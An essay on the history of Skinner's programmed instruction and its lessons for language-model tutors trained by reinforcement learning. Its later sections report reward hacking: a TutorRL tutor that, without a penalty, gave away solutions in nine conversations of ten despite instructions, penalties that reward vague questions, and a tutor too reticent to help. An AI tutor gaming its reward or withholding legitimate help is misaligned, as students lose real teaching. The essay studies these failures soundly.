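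Results on step size also conflicted. Coulson and Silberman (1960) and Campbell (1961) found that students learned more from small steps than from large ones. Briggs, Shay, and Smith and Moore found no difference. Results from Evans, Glaser and Homme (1960) and Goldbeck and Campbell (1962) suggested that medium-sized steps were best.

Klaus ran one of the larger trials in 1964. He prepared three versions of each of two programs, with different step sizes, and randomly assigned 192 students to the versions within three levels of intelligence. Students made more errors with larger steps, but they scored no better or worse on the test or on a transfer test, which asked them to use the material in a new way. The result is less damaging to Skinner than it looks, because the students were well above average, with a mean IQ of 117, and even the largest-step version of one program had an error rate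 of only 9.4 percent. All the versions of that program therefore had small steps by the usual standard of one error in ten.

Krumboltz showed in 1963 that a low error rate was not a reliable sign that students were learning. Students made more errors when he added irrelevant information to the frames and fewer when he added hints, but neither change affected their scores on the final test. When he made them choose between plausible alternatives, they made more errors and also scored higher. Skinner, however, had rejected multiple choice because he expected plausible wrong answers to strengthen the wrong responses. Gordon points out that the alternatives also gave the students more relevant material to think about, so the errors themselves may not have helped.

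Easy frames could also be dull. Lipson, an adult who worked through such a program in 1962, wrote that the correct answers came with "what amounted to dulling certainty". Researchers called this the pall effect and found little evidence that it reduced learning in the short run. Eigen and Feldhusen, for example, found no general relation between students' attitudes to a program and how much they learned from it. But results from students whom an experimenter keeps at the desk for an hour may not hold for students who must choose to come back every day.

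### The order of the frames

Skinner arranged his frames carefully. In one 35-frame program on light for high-school physics, the phrase "fine wire" describes part of a flashlight bulb in frame 2, and frame 4 introduces the word "filament". Students have to supply "filament" in frame 5, where it goes next to the familiar phrase, and again in frame 9 without that help. A student who saw frame 9 first would have no clue to the answer.

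Several experimenters shuffled the frames to test whether their order mattered. Roe, Case and Roe (1962) gave a 71-frame program on elementary probability to two groups of college students, one in its proper order and one scrambled, and the groups learned about equally well. Levin and Baker (1963) found much the same when they scrambled part of a geometry program for second graders.

These results would be surprising if each frame shaped a response that the next one built on, but less so if students read the frames as text, kept a puzzling one in mind and understood it when a later frame supplied the missing information. Programs were also highly repetitive. Skinner's group scattered the terms and facts from one set of frames through later sets so that a student who missed something would soon meet it again.

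But a program of 71 frames is short, and order matters more over a longer sequence. In a series of studies, Eigen and Feldhusen found that students' mastery of one stage was a main determinant of their success at the next, more important than reading ability or IQ. A teacher could probably shuffle the frames within a lesson on adding fractions without much harm, but could not safely teach that lesson before the one on what a fraction is.

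### Feedback as information

Gordon thought that the experiments on step size and on confirmation conflicted because each ignored the other variable. The printed answer tells the student nothing if the hints in a frame make it obvious, but it is worth reading if the frame leaves the student unsure. A frame that is too hard would also make the feedback useless, because the student could not connect it with anything.

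Gordon tested this on seventh graders at a junior high school in Lansing, Michigan, with four versions of a program on static electricity and simple batteries. The easiest gave the first letter or two of every answer. The next was the basic program, which he had tried out and revised twice to reduce errors. For the two hardest, he took out review frames and key words. Each version came with or without the correct answers, which made eight programs. He divided the pupils into thirds by their previous achievement in science, assigned them to the programs at random within each third, and analysed the results of 384 of them.

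Feedback made no significant difference overall. With 192 pupils receiving feedback and 192 not, the trial would have detected an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation at least two times in three. On the knowledge test, however, feedback did not help with the two easier versions but began to help with the moderately difficult one. Pupils who got feedback also rated themselves as less bored. The effect of feedback was small compared with that of pupils' prior knowledge, and it did not differ between strong and weak pupils. When Gordon retested the pupils after the summer, about five months later, neither step size nor feedback had affected how much they had forgotten.

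Feedback had a similar pattern of effects in two quite different tasks. When Angell and Lumsdaine (1959) had people learn pairs of items, feedback made no difference once the learners had seen the correct pairs two or more times beforehand. Wittrock and Twelker (1964) asked students to decipher ten cryptograms. Being told the correct answer improved learning, retention and transfer when the students had received little direction, and did almost nothing when they had received plenty.

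In 1977 Raymond Kulhavy concluded that feedback is useful mainly because it corrects errors. Roper tested this in *Feedback in Computer Assisted Instruction* (1977), using a computer program that accompanied a statistics course. Some students saw the correct answer after each question, some learned only whether they were right or wrong, and some got no feedback. Those who saw the correct answer learned most, and those who got no feedback learned least. A student who answers correctly learns the same thing from "correct" as from seeing the answer, so the extra gain from seeing it must have come mostly from the questions that students got wrong.

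In *Feedback in Written Instruction* (1989), Kulhavy and Stock made students' certainty about their answers central to their account of feedback. They argued that students pay the most attention to feedback when they were sure of a wrong answer, because they have found a mistake they did not know they were making. Students who were sure of a right answer barely look at the feedback.

If feedback carries information, it need not be immediate either. In the early 1960s Yvonne Brackbill's group found that a short delay improved the retention of meaningful material, and Kulhavy and Richard Anderson (1972) found the same with a delay of a day or more and a test a week later. They argued that students forget their wrong answers during the delay, so those answers no longer compete with the right ones. Skinner designed his machine on the opposite assumption, that feedback should be immediate, although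 a day's delay would hardly suit a student who needs the answer to go on to the next step.

Butler, Karpicke and Roediger (2008) found that confirming right answers helps students remember the ones they were unsure of. In those cases, though, the feedback also gives students new information. Smith and Kimball (2010), in *Learning From Feedback*, conclude that feedback probably both strengthens right answers and corrects wrong ones, and that researchers do not yet understand well when it does each.

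### Pressey's objection and the programmers' defence

Pressey attacked Skinner's approach in articles in 1963 and 1964. He thought psychologists had borrowed the wrong model of learning. Pigeons and rats have no language, so an experimenter has to build up their behaviour piece by piece. But a person who can read takes in an argument as a whole, looks ahead and back, uses the headings and skips what is already familiar. A program that shows one sentence at a time prevents all this. Ultican's *Machine Teaching Requires Behaviorist Approach*, which quotes from Watters's history, reports that Pressey also drew on the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. Pressey argued that children pass through stages of development without "the accretion of bit learning stuck on by reinforcements".

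Pressey proposed that students first read a chapter or hear a lesson as usual, then answer questions with immediate feedback to find and correct their misunderstandings. He had always intended a similar use for his own machine, so he was not a neutral critic. But his proposal fits the evidence that feedback works best on mistakes, and the results with scrambled frames suggest that students do more than respond to one frame at a time. The argument is strongest for good readers, since Gotkin's pupils, who were three years behind, could not learn much from any kind of print.

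Defenders of programmed instruction replied that many programs were badly written and that experiments on bad programs showed little about the method. Markle complained in 1967 that writers cared more about the outward form of a program than about what students learned from it. The method also did not have to produce rote learning. *Programming for Automated Instruction*, a guide for writers, gives the example of a question comparing whales and sharks, and says students should never memorise a fixed wording of the answer but should learn several ways of saying it.

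This defence can become empty if a disappointing result is the only sign of a bad program. James Holland, who had worked with Skinner at Harvard, found an independent test of a program's quality. He blacked out as many words as he could without causing students to make more errors. The more he could remove, the less of the text students needed in order to answer. In the frames on the mean shown earlier, a pupil who has just read about the mean could complete "their m____ is 7" with everything else blacked out.

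Holland and his colleague Kemp applied the test in 1966 to a dozen programs that other researchers had used to compare written with silent answers. Writing the answers had tended to help in programs where students needed most of the text to answer, and to make no difference where much of the text was superfluous. This explains at least part of the conflict in the results. It also supports a different rule from Skinner's, that answering must require the student to think about the content, whether or not anyone then confirms the answer. Behaviour analysts still defend programmed instruction, and Weatherly counts it among their field's greatest contributions to education.

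### What the experiments refuted

The experiments left Skinner's general theory almost intact. In that theory, a consequence counts as a reinforcer only if it makes the behaviour more frequent. When confirmation made no difference, a follower of Skinner could say that it had not been a reinforcer for those students, or that something else had already reinforced them. Skinner allowed for this in a passage that New Learning Online's *Skinner’s Behaviourism* reprints. He says that immediate reinforcement is desirable but that intermittent and remote reinforcers matter too, and that a good student "knows that he knows" and finds this reinforcing. He also regarded silent thought as a kind of behaviour, so silent answers did not contradict him either. No experiment of this type could have counted against so flexible a theory, because students might reinforce themselves even when the printed answers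 were removed.

Skinner had said that programs taught because they immediately reinforced every correct response, but students learned about as much when that reinforcement was missing. A machine can work for reasons its inventor did not intend, although Eugene Galanter, another early enthusiast, had claimed in 1959 that teaching machines, "when they work, are a theory of teaching". Students had to attend to every sentence and practise constantly, and they read a text that its writer had tried out and revised. Each of these could have helped them without any reinforcement from the printed answer. Ernest Hilgard, a psychologist who reviewed the research in 1963, concluded that progress in programmed learning had owed very little to the strict application of any learning theory.

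The design rules held only under certain conditions. Writing the answer helped when the frame required thought or when the test was delayed. Feedback helped when students were wrong or unsure. Small steps helped some students with some material, but steps that were too small made the feedback pointless. The order of frames mattered little within a short lesson.

Gordon had hoped to apply his findings to ordinary teaching but decided that it was too different from his experiment. In a classroom the teacher sets the pace, only a few pupils answer, and they listen instead of reading. A student typing to an AI tutor is closer to his seventh graders in these respects, so the findings about feedback are a reasonable guide to what such a tutor should do. A tutor that praises every correct step repeats the least useful part of Skinner's machine. Feedback helps most after a mistake, and an AI tutor's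 great advantage over a printed frame is that it can respond to the particular mistake a student has made.

Researchers train these tutors on simulated students that fit the later account of feedback much better than Skinner's. A simulated student with frozen weights, like the one Macina and colleagues used, can only use the information in the conversation. It may show whether an explanation clears up a mistake, but not whether a hundred easy questions would bore a child.

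## Reinforcement of the tutor: how a language model is trained to teach

Training makes some of a language model's replies more likely and others less likely, so researchers who want a better tutor first need a way to tell good replies from bad ones. Google has asked people to judge the replies. Other researchers have used a model's forecast of the student's next answer, or a simulated student's success after the conversation. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies of tutors built on language models, most published since 2022, and found only 15 that trained the tutor specifically for teaching.

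### Training on people's judgments

Google trained its first LearnLM tutor only on examples of teaching. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team adjusted the weights of Gemini 1.0 to make the tutor's lines in sample conversations more probable. Good samples were scarce. The team paid human tutors to chat with learners, but the quality of the conversations was uneven and the transcripts contained remarks such as "looks like our time is up". The final version relied instead on conversations in which models played both parts, word problems rewritten as dialogues, and a small number of "golden" conversations that teachers had helped to write. The team considered reinforcement learning the most promising next step but had not yet tried it for teaching.

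Google took that step later in 2024. *LearnLM* explains that each training conversation began with a written instruction about how the tutor should behave, such as using a motivating tone or not revealing the answer. Raters labelled the model's replies according to how well they followed the instruction, and Google used these labels to train a reward model, which predicts the label a rater would give. The reward model could score far more replies than people could read, and reinforcement learning made the high-scoring replies more probable. Training on examples had improved the model somewhat, but reinforcement learning was significantly more effective. Google attributes this to the raters' labels capturing subtle differences in how the model interpreted an instruction over a long conversation.

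The reward therefore measured how closely the model followed a described way of teaching. Google chose this because it had found no single definition of good teaching that suited every age, subject and culture, and it wanted teachers and developers to write their own. But a tutor could earn as much reward for following a bad teaching instruction as for following a good one.

To test LearnLM, Google asked experienced tutors to play learners in 49 scenarios, each time with two unnamed AI tutors in turn. Other experts then read the transcripts and compared the two. In more than 10,000 assessments, they preferred LearnLM by an average of 31 percent over GPT-4o, 11 percent over Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13 percent over Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model from which Google had made LearnLM. These percentages measure how strongly the experts leaned towards LearnLM on a seven-point scale, not what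 share of them chose it. The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most informative, because the main difference between the two models was LearnLM's added training for teaching.

The people who had played the learners were less impressed than the experts who rated the transcripts. They preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o, but had no clear preference between LearnLM and either of the other two models. Many who favoured LearnLM mentioned that it made them work for the answer, while one complained that it was "too reticent to help by giving answers". No one took a test afterwards, and Google acknowledged that it was unclear how well the experts' ratings would predict learning.

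Google's next comparison, *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), again relied on the preferences of educators and experts, this time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had LearnLM built in. One evaluator wrote that the rival tutor "simply gave the student the answers to the questions". Google has since reported a trial of LearnLM with real students.

### Training on the predicted next answer

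Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, based part of the score on what the student would do next. They used MathDial, a collection of tutoring conversations about arithmetic word problems. Crowd workers played the tutors, and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, played students who had got the problem wrong.

For each tutor turn, the researchers collected four candidate replies: the crowd worker's own, one from GPT-4o, and one each from Llama models with 8 billion and 3 billion weights. GPT-4o's instructions included the scoring criteria, while the Llama models had only a general instruction to act as a mathematics tutor. The smallest model was useful because its replies were often poor, and this kind of training needs bad examples as well as good ones.

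Each candidate received two marks. A student model, which estimates from the conversation what the learner knows, predicted the probability that the student would answer the tutor's question correctly in the next turn. GPT-4o then graded the reply from 1 to 10 on a rubric that covered accuracy, progress, identifying the mistake, useful hints, withholding the final answer and encouragement. The combined score was

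s = λ × y + (1 − λ) × r

where y is the predicted probability, r is the rubric grade rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and λ (lambda) sets how much each counts. In the main experiment λ was 0.5, which weighted them equally. When two candidates for the same turn differed by more than 0.1, the researchers put them in the training set as a pair, with the higher-scoring reply marked as the preferred one. This gave them 9,662 pairs.

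In one test conversation, a shopkeeper buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen, and the student has forgotten to subtract the cost. The human tutor pointed this out and told the student to try again, a reply that received a predicted probability of 0.33 and a rubric grade of 4. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen itself and asked for the total, which received 0.59 and 10. The model that Scarlatos and colleagues trained asked only for the cost of half a dozen, adding "how much is $50 divided by 2?", and received 0.84 and 10. With λ at 0.5, GPT-4o's reply scores 0.795 and the trained model's scores 0.92.

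Training had two stages. First the 8-billion-weight Llama model learned to imitate about 3,000 of GPT-4o's replies. The researchers then applied direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of replies without a separate reward model. For each pair, it computes a loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p_w / q_w) − log(p_l / q_l) ] )

Here p_w and p_l are the probabilities that the model being trained gives to the preferred and the rejected reply, and q_w and q_l are the probabilities from a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.41 with β at 0.5, a common value. Scarlatos and colleagues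 set β to 0.1, which lowers the loss only to 0.63, so training tends to push the model much further from its starting point. They found this necessary to raise the predicted probability of a correct answer.

On 588 conversations that the model had not trained on, the average predicted probability of a correct student answer was 0.65 after the trained tutor's replies, 0.49 after GPT-4o's and 0.45 after the human tutors'. The trained tutor's rubric grade was 9.37, almost the same as the 9.40 of GPT-4o, a much larger model. But the student model and grader that produced these scores had also scored the training pairs, so the test mainly confirms that training raised the scores it was meant to raise.

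The tutor raised them mostly by asking smaller and more concrete questions. No one had told it to do this, and the researchers describe the behaviour as emerging from the score. Training had brought the tutor closer to Skinner's rule that every step should be small enough for the student to take.

The only check with people was weak. Two university students ranked three possible replies for each of 50 tutor turns by how likely each reply was to lead to a correct answer. The trained tutor's replies had an average rank of 1.75, against 2.13 for GPT-4o and 2.12 for the human tutors. But the correlation between the two raters' rankings was only 0.06, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Their rankings also had a correlation of only 0.08 with the student model's forecasts, so they do little to support those forecasts.

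The student model had done better on MathDial itself. Given a question the student went on to answer correctly and one the student got wrong, the model assigned the first a higher chance of a correct answer about 76 percent of the time. But the students in MathDial were simulated by GPT-3.5, and Scarlatos and colleagues call the absence of real students the most significant limitation of their work.

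### Training on whole simulated conversations

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues scored whole conversations instead of single replies, in a system that later papers call TutorRL. The tutor was a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, and the student was a Llama model with 8 billion. On its own, the student solved about a quarter of the problems. The student opened a random half of the conversations with an attempted solution, and the tutor opened the rest. Conversations lasted at most 16 turns, and the tutor earned a small bonus for finishing sooner.

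After each conversation the student tried the same problem eight times, with the conversation still in view. A judge, another Qwen model, then read the conversation twice to check whether the tutor had given away the solution and twice to check its manner, for example whether its messages were short and it let the student do most of the talking. The main part of the reward was

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ

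where r_sol is the share of the eight attempts that were correct, and r_ped is 1 if the judge accepted the conversation on all four readings and 0 otherwise. This λ has a different role from the one in Scarlatos and colleagues' score, as it is a penalty for rejected conversations. Three imagined conversations about the same problem show its effect.

| What the tutor does | Correct attempts | Judge | Reward, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 0.75 | Reward, λ = 1.5 |
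|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the solution | 8 of 8 | rejects | 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Guides the student well | 5 of 8 | accepts | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Asks vague questions | 2 of 8 | accepts | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a penalty, stating the solution is the best strategy. With a penalty of 0.75, good guidance is the best strategy, but vague questions do no better than stating the solution. With a penalty of 1.5, even useless questions do better than stating the solution, so a tutor can avoid the penalty without teaching anything.

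The training method, group relative policy optimization, has the tutor hold eight conversations about each problem and compares their rewards. If the average reward is 0.4, all the tutor's utterances in a conversation that earned 0.625 become more probable, and those in a conversation that earned 0.25 become less probable. Because conversations are compared only within their group, the best of eight poor conversations is still reinforced. One training run covered about 2,000 problems, or roughly 16,000 conversations, and cost around $400 in computing.

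Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues then tested the tutors on 500 new problems, using a judge from a different family of models to detect leaks.

| Tutor | Rise in student's success (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights, before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
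| Trained, λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| Trained, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

All the trained tutors had the same written instruction never to reveal the answer. With no penalty, the tutor revealed it in nine conversations out of ten, so the reward had overridden the instruction. A larger penalty generally reduced both leaks and the student's success, but the tutor at λ = 1.0 leaked more and helped the student less than the one at 0.75, which suggests that small differences between neighbouring rows are partly chance. A tutor trained on the penalty alone, rewarded only for the judge's approval, raised the student's success by 7.6 points, less than the model did before training.

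LearnLM gave away almost nothing and helped this student very little. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suspect that it holds back even when a student needs direct help, the same complaint made by the person who found it "too reticent". The test may also suit LearnLM badly, because Google designed LearnLM to teach people, not a Llama model that can reread the whole conversation.

One version of the reinforcement learning had little effect on the model's own mathematics. The model solved 86.8 percent of a set of school word problems before training and 86.1 percent after it, but only 79.5 percent after training on examples of accepted conversations. On a separate benchmark, a scoring model compares the tutor's replies with those of human teachers. The proportion of the tutor's replies rated better at guiding the student rose from 37 percent to 57 percent at λ = 1.25. The tutor did not get better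 at locating or correcting a student's mistakes, which matters because in the experiments of the 1960s and 1970s feedback was most useful after a mistake.

The judge's instructions covered leaks, length and manner, but not whether the mathematics was right, so the judge could overlook a tutor's mistake. Correctness entered the reward only through the student's final attempts. In one conversation that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues print as a good example, the tutor gave the wrong answer. In the problem, someone meant to square a number on a calculator but pressed the square-root key and got 9, and the student had to find what the answer should have been. The number was 81, so the right answer is 81 × 81 = 6,561. The tutor said that the original number must be 9 squared, had the student work that out, then announced that 81 was the final answer and congratulated the student for having "figured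 it out on your own".

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained and tested the tutor only on mathematics and only with a single simulated student. They advise caution before anyone uses it with real students.

### The argument from the word "reinforcement"

The history of programmed instruction suggests a quick argument against all of these tutors. Skinner relied on reinforcement, which turned out to add little to learning, and the new tutors rely on it too, so they repeat his mistake. His influence on the field makes the argument more tempting. Watters calls his technology of behaviour "foundational for education technology".

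The argument depends on using "reinforcement" in two senses. The experiments tested reinforcement of the student, whereas the new training reinforces the tutor. Pupils learned as much when no one confirmed their answers, but it does not follow that a computer program cannot learn to teach from numerical scores.

Reinforcing pupils by confirming their answers did little for them, but changing the penalty in TutorRL's reward cut the share of conversations with a leaked solution from 89.5 percent to 5.4 percent. The danger is that a tutor trained this way will learn whatever raises its score, including giving away answers.

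A tutor trained this way may also try to reinforce the student. The rubric of Scarlatos and colleagues gives credit for encouragement, and the TutorRL tutor told its simulated student "Perfect, Sam!" after the wrong answer about the calculator. The old experiments are evidence against this habit, but they are equally evidence against praise from a chatbot not trained this way.

Another version of the argument avoids the word "reinforcement". Skinner treated learning as a change in observable behaviour, and the new rewards are also based on behaviour, mainly correct answers. This objection is better because it concerns the evidence people use to improve the teaching. Skinner also had a method for improving his programs, separate from his reinforcement of the student.

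### Revising a program from its error record

In his 1958 article, Skinner described an "unexpected advantage" of teaching machines: they gave feedback to the person who wrote the program. The machine for younger children could show which frames commonly led to wrong answers. Older students wrote their answers on paper strips, which the writer could read. A trial run soon showed where a frame needed rewording or a sequence needed more steps, and Skinner called the student the program writer's "final authority". Lecturers, textbook authors and film makers had nothing comparable. They might find that one book taught better than another, but they could hardly tell which sentence was causing the trouble.

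The practice of trying out material on learners and revising it spread well beyond teaching machines. Abedor reports in *Development and Validation of a Model Explicating the Formative Evaluation Process* that virtually all theoretical models for developing instruction came to include it, but that most of the procedures were either too general to be useful or suitable only for simple programmed texts.

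A student's answer therefore had two uses in Skinner's system. The machine confirmed it to the student at once, and the writer later used the record of it to improve the frame. Reinforcement learning for tutors descends from the second use, because it changes the teaching. The resemblance is closest in the work of Scarlatos and colleagues, who predict the probability that a student will answer the next question correctly. Subtracting that probability from one gives the equivalent of a frame's error rate, so a question with a probability of 0.84 has an expected error rate of 16 percent.

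Krumboltz's extra hints reduced errors without raising final test scores, and a tutor trained to increase correct next answers could improve its score in the same way. By the standards of programmed instruction, though, the questions from Scarlatos and colleagues' tutor are still fairly hard. Its average of 0.65 corresponds to 35 errors in every 100 answers, while program writers commonly aimed for fewer than ten, so the student would often have a mistake to learn from.

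The comparison also has limits, because a program writer could see which frame had failed and look at the wrong answers to consider why. TutorRL assigns one number to a whole conversation and adjusts all the tutor's utterances in it alike, so an excellent question in a failed conversation becomes less likely along with the bad ones. The method relies on thousands of conversations to correct this, since good questions should turn up more often in the successful ones.

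Skinner's writers, by contrast, learned from a few dozen real students. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) explains that simulated students are used because reinforcement learning with real students is difficult to run on a large scale. Some researchers are trying to make simulated students more like real ones by training them on records of real students, as in *StudentSim* (2026).

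The new tutors depart from Skinner on how much to tell the student. He noticed that teachers who wrote programs found it hard to leave in a frame that "gives the point away", but he thought nothing could be more effective if something else kept the student motivated. TutorRL penalises the tutor for giving away too much, which avoids Skinner's mistake but could lead the tutor to tell students too little.

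### If students trained the tutor

A homework app could train its tutor only on feedback from its users. Students tap a thumb up or a thumb down after every reply, and the developers regularly train the tutor to produce more of what students liked. When a student is stuck on the equation 3x + 5 = 20, one possible reply works through the algebra and says that x is 5. Another asks what the student could subtract from both sides. If eight students in ten approve of the first reply and five in ten approve of the second, then after enough rounds of training the tutor will mostly solve equations for students instead of asking questions that help them do it themselves.

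Here the student reinforces the teacher. The student is like the experimenter in Skinner's laboratory who hands out food, and the tutor is like the pigeon that pecks the disk. The tutor also reinforces the student, who gets the homework done and comes back the next evening. Each makes the other's behaviour more frequent, but the student may still be unable to solve an equation alone.

The reward could instead be students' marks in an examination they take a month later without the app, with no ratings involved. The training algorithm would be the same and would still act on the tutor, but it would favour replies that help students to solve equations by themselves. Whether the tutor teaches well therefore depends on what the reward measures and when. Knowing that it was trained by reinforcement, or who supplies the reward, is not enough to tell.

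Some students might not prefer the finished solution. Three adults learning the programming language Python told Jurenka and colleagues in interviews that they did not want a tutor to give away too much, because they took pride in working things out. But these three had a personal interest in the subject. Jurenka and colleagues also warn that students can easily get direct answers to their homework from a chatbot and wrongly believe they have mastered the material. A tutor trained on ratings would probably learn to teach differently depending on which of these groups used it most.

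### A quick sign of learning

Programmed instruction and the new tutors both depend on a quick, easily observed sign of learning. Program writers used the answer to a frame. Scarlatos and colleagues use the predicted answer to the tutor's next question, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues use the solution to a problem that the student has just discussed. LearnLM's reward came from raters and depended on observing the tutor rather than the student, so it is a step further from learning.

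These choices had practical reasons. To fix a frame, a writer needed to know how students had answered it. A training run needs thousands of scores within a couple of days, so they can't come from testing thousands of students a month later. Adak and colleagues describe the resulting tradeoff. Rewards given at every turn are easier to learn from but also easier to obtain without teaching. Rewards based on later outcomes reflect learning more closely, but they are noisier and, in current systems, depend on how realistic the simulated student is.

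Pressey's fast learners forgot most of the material within a week, an early example of how quick signs of learning can mislead. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a delayed test of whether students can transfer what they learned would be a better measure than the one they used. The 2026 tutor of Macina and colleagues partly meets this standard, since its simulated student must solve a new variant of the problem with the tutor's words hidden, but the test still comes right after the conversation.

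## Right answers without learning: overprompting then, answer leakage now

A student can give the right answer without learning anything, by following an obvious cue, reading the answer first or repeating what a tutor has just said. Psychologists in the 1960s had to work out which right answers showed learning, and AI researchers now face the same problem.

### Cues that gave the answer away

Overprompting means giving so many cues that the student can answer correctly without learning. Skinner tried to avoid it by fading his cues. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 13* (2022) reprints his example of a student learning four lines of poetry. In the first frame, the student fills in a few unimportant letters missing from a line. Later frames leave out more and more. After 20 or 24 frames the student can recite all four lines without help, perhaps without having made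 a mistake. The early cues do no harm, because the last frame has none and the only aim is to recite the lines.

Many other programs kept too many cues, which McDonald and colleagues trace to the theory behind them. In that theory, teaching alone determines what a student does, so a wrong answer means the teaching moved too fast, and the remedy is a smaller step with an easier question. Susan Markle stated this premise in 1969, writing that "the student learns only what he has been led to do".

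The usual way of revising a program probably made matters worse. A writer who saw many wrong answers to a frame could improve the explanation or add a hint, and either change lowered the error rate. But Krumboltz's hints had reduced errors without raising test scores, so a writer who watched only the errors might think a program was improving when students were learning no more than before.

McDonald and colleagues cite Holliday (1983), who found that overprompted students often paid less attention because they realised the program would make up for it. Overprompting also left students bored and unmotivated, although the programs' writers had hoped constant success would motivate them.

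### The blackout ratio

Students rarely get an overprompted frame wrong, so the error rate could not reveal overprompting. Holland's blackout test, which he and Kemp published in 1965, detects it by measuring the blackout ratio. *Eye Movements as a Function of Response Contingencies Measured by Blackout Technique* (Doran and Holland, 1971) defines this ratio as the percentage of the material that one can delete without increasing the error rate.

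The ratio depends heavily on which word the writer leaves out. The table shows one invented sentence turned into two different frames.

| Missing word | What the student sees | Words the student needs | Share of the other words that could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | In winter the land loses heat faster than the deep water of a lake, so by J______ the land is colder than the lake. | winter, by | 21 of 23 (91%) |
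| colder | In winter the land loses heat faster than the deep water of a lake, so by January the land is ______ than the lake. | land loses heat faster than lake; land is … than lake | 13 of 23 (57%) |

Students would rarely get either frame wrong, but they could fill in "January" without noticing anything about heat, whereas they have to follow the reasoning to fill in "colder". The percentages here are estimates. To measure the ratio properly, a researcher has to black out the words, give the frames to students and count their mistakes.

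Holland and Kemp found that writing answers tended to help in programs with a low blackout ratio. *Using Computer Delivery to Examine Interactive and Non-Interactive Response Modes* (Wong, 1993) reports that Holland and Kemp also thought many early programs contained so much unnecessary text that it overprompted the answers and reduced learning.

Doran and Holland then tested whether students read overprompted material less carefully. They prepared two versions of the same program, one with a high blackout ratio and one with a low ratio, that differed only in which words were missing. Eighteen undergraduates each worked through half of the material in one version and half in the other, with the order varied between students, while a camera recorded where they looked and for how long. They looked at fewer places, and for less time, in the high-ratio version. The experiment was small, but each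 student read both versions, so differences in reading ability cannot explain the result. Less looking does not prove less learning, though students can hardly learn from sentences they don't read.

In a passage quoted by Gordon, Skinner claims that immediate feedback "encourages a more careful reading of programmed material" than students give to an ordinary text. The eye movements suggest that students read only as much as they need to answer the question, a condition he did not mention.

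An experiment by Goldbeck and Campbell (1962) supports the same conclusion. They gave 63 junior high school students a 35-item program in history and geography, with easy, intermediate and difficult versions of the items. Some students wrote their answers, some only thought of them, and others read completed items with the key words underlined. Writing helped most with the intermediate items, made no difference with the difficult ones and lowered scores with the easy ones.

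Sigmund Tobias, an educational psychologist, offered a different explanation for the conflicting results. In 1969 he used a 143-frame program on the heart and blood vessels in which some frames asked for familiar words and others for technical terms. College students who wrote their answers learned more of the technical material than students who only read it, by 9.4 percent, but did no better on the familiar material. On this view, writing an answer helps when the word is new to the student. However, Entwistle, Huggins and Phelps (1968) found no benefit from writing answers among 100 engineering students learning a programming language, even for technical terms. The explanations overlap, since a familiar word is also easier to guess from a few cues.

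### Seeing the answer first

Students could also avoid the work by looking up the answer. According to Molenda, a teaching machine's mechanism was mainly there to prevent peeking. Printed programs could not prevent it, and Raymond Kulhavy noted in 1977 that students using them often read the answer before the rest of the frame.

Computers could hide the answer until a student responded, so psychologists could test whether peeking mattered. Richard Anderson, Kulhavy and Thomas Andre gave 119 college students a programmed introduction to population genetics on a computer, changing only when the answer appeared. They report in *Conditions under which feedback facilitates learning from programmed lessons* (1972) that students did significantly better on the final test when the answer appeared after their response than when it appeared before. Students who see the answer first have no chance to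 make a mistake and then correct it.

Wong thinks this makes printed programs unsuitable for experiments. The objection applies to some of the trials in which confirming answers made no difference. If students who had the printed answers copied some of them, they practiced less than the students without them, which could have cancelled out the benefit of the feedback. So those trials may understate the effect of feedback on students who answer before looking.

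Roger Tudor and Darrel Bostow used a computer to control the order in 1991. They randomly assigned 75 students to five groups of 15, each using a different version of a 315-frame program on how to write automated instruction. Two groups only read, one with the answers displayed as feedback. A third group thought of the answers, and the last two typed them. Average scores on the final test ranged from 35 percent for students who read complete sentences to 49 percent for students who typed answers and had them corrected. Wong's replication, with 40 undergraduates and a 90-frame program, also found the largest gains among students who typed. His groups were very small, and students who read the frames with the answers in view did about as well as those who thought of the answers or said them aloud.

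Peeking cannot explain every disappointing result, though. In 1962 Keisler and McNeil taught physical science to 198 primary-school children with a 432-frame program on a machine that did not let them look ahead. Children who had to choose the right picture learned no more than children who simply watched each frame for five seconds. Preventing peeking helps only if answering takes thought, and if this program's questions were as easy as those in many programs of the time, choosing the picture may have required little.

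### Why testing the same problem encourages telling

An AI tutor can give away the answer much more directly than a frame can. Answer leakage means the tutor gives the student the solution or leaves only a trivial step. A tutor that leaks answers resembles a program that overprompts, except that the tutor may have learned to do so in training.

TutorRL, the system of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, tested its simulated student on the problem that the tutor and student had just discussed, with the whole conversation still visible to the student. Suppose the problem is to find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085. If the tutor says that the factors are 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, which add up to 53, the student only has to copy 53 from the conversation, as if answering a frame with the answer column uncovered. A student may still make some mistakes after good guidance, so the easiest way for the tutor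 to earn a high reward is to state the answer.

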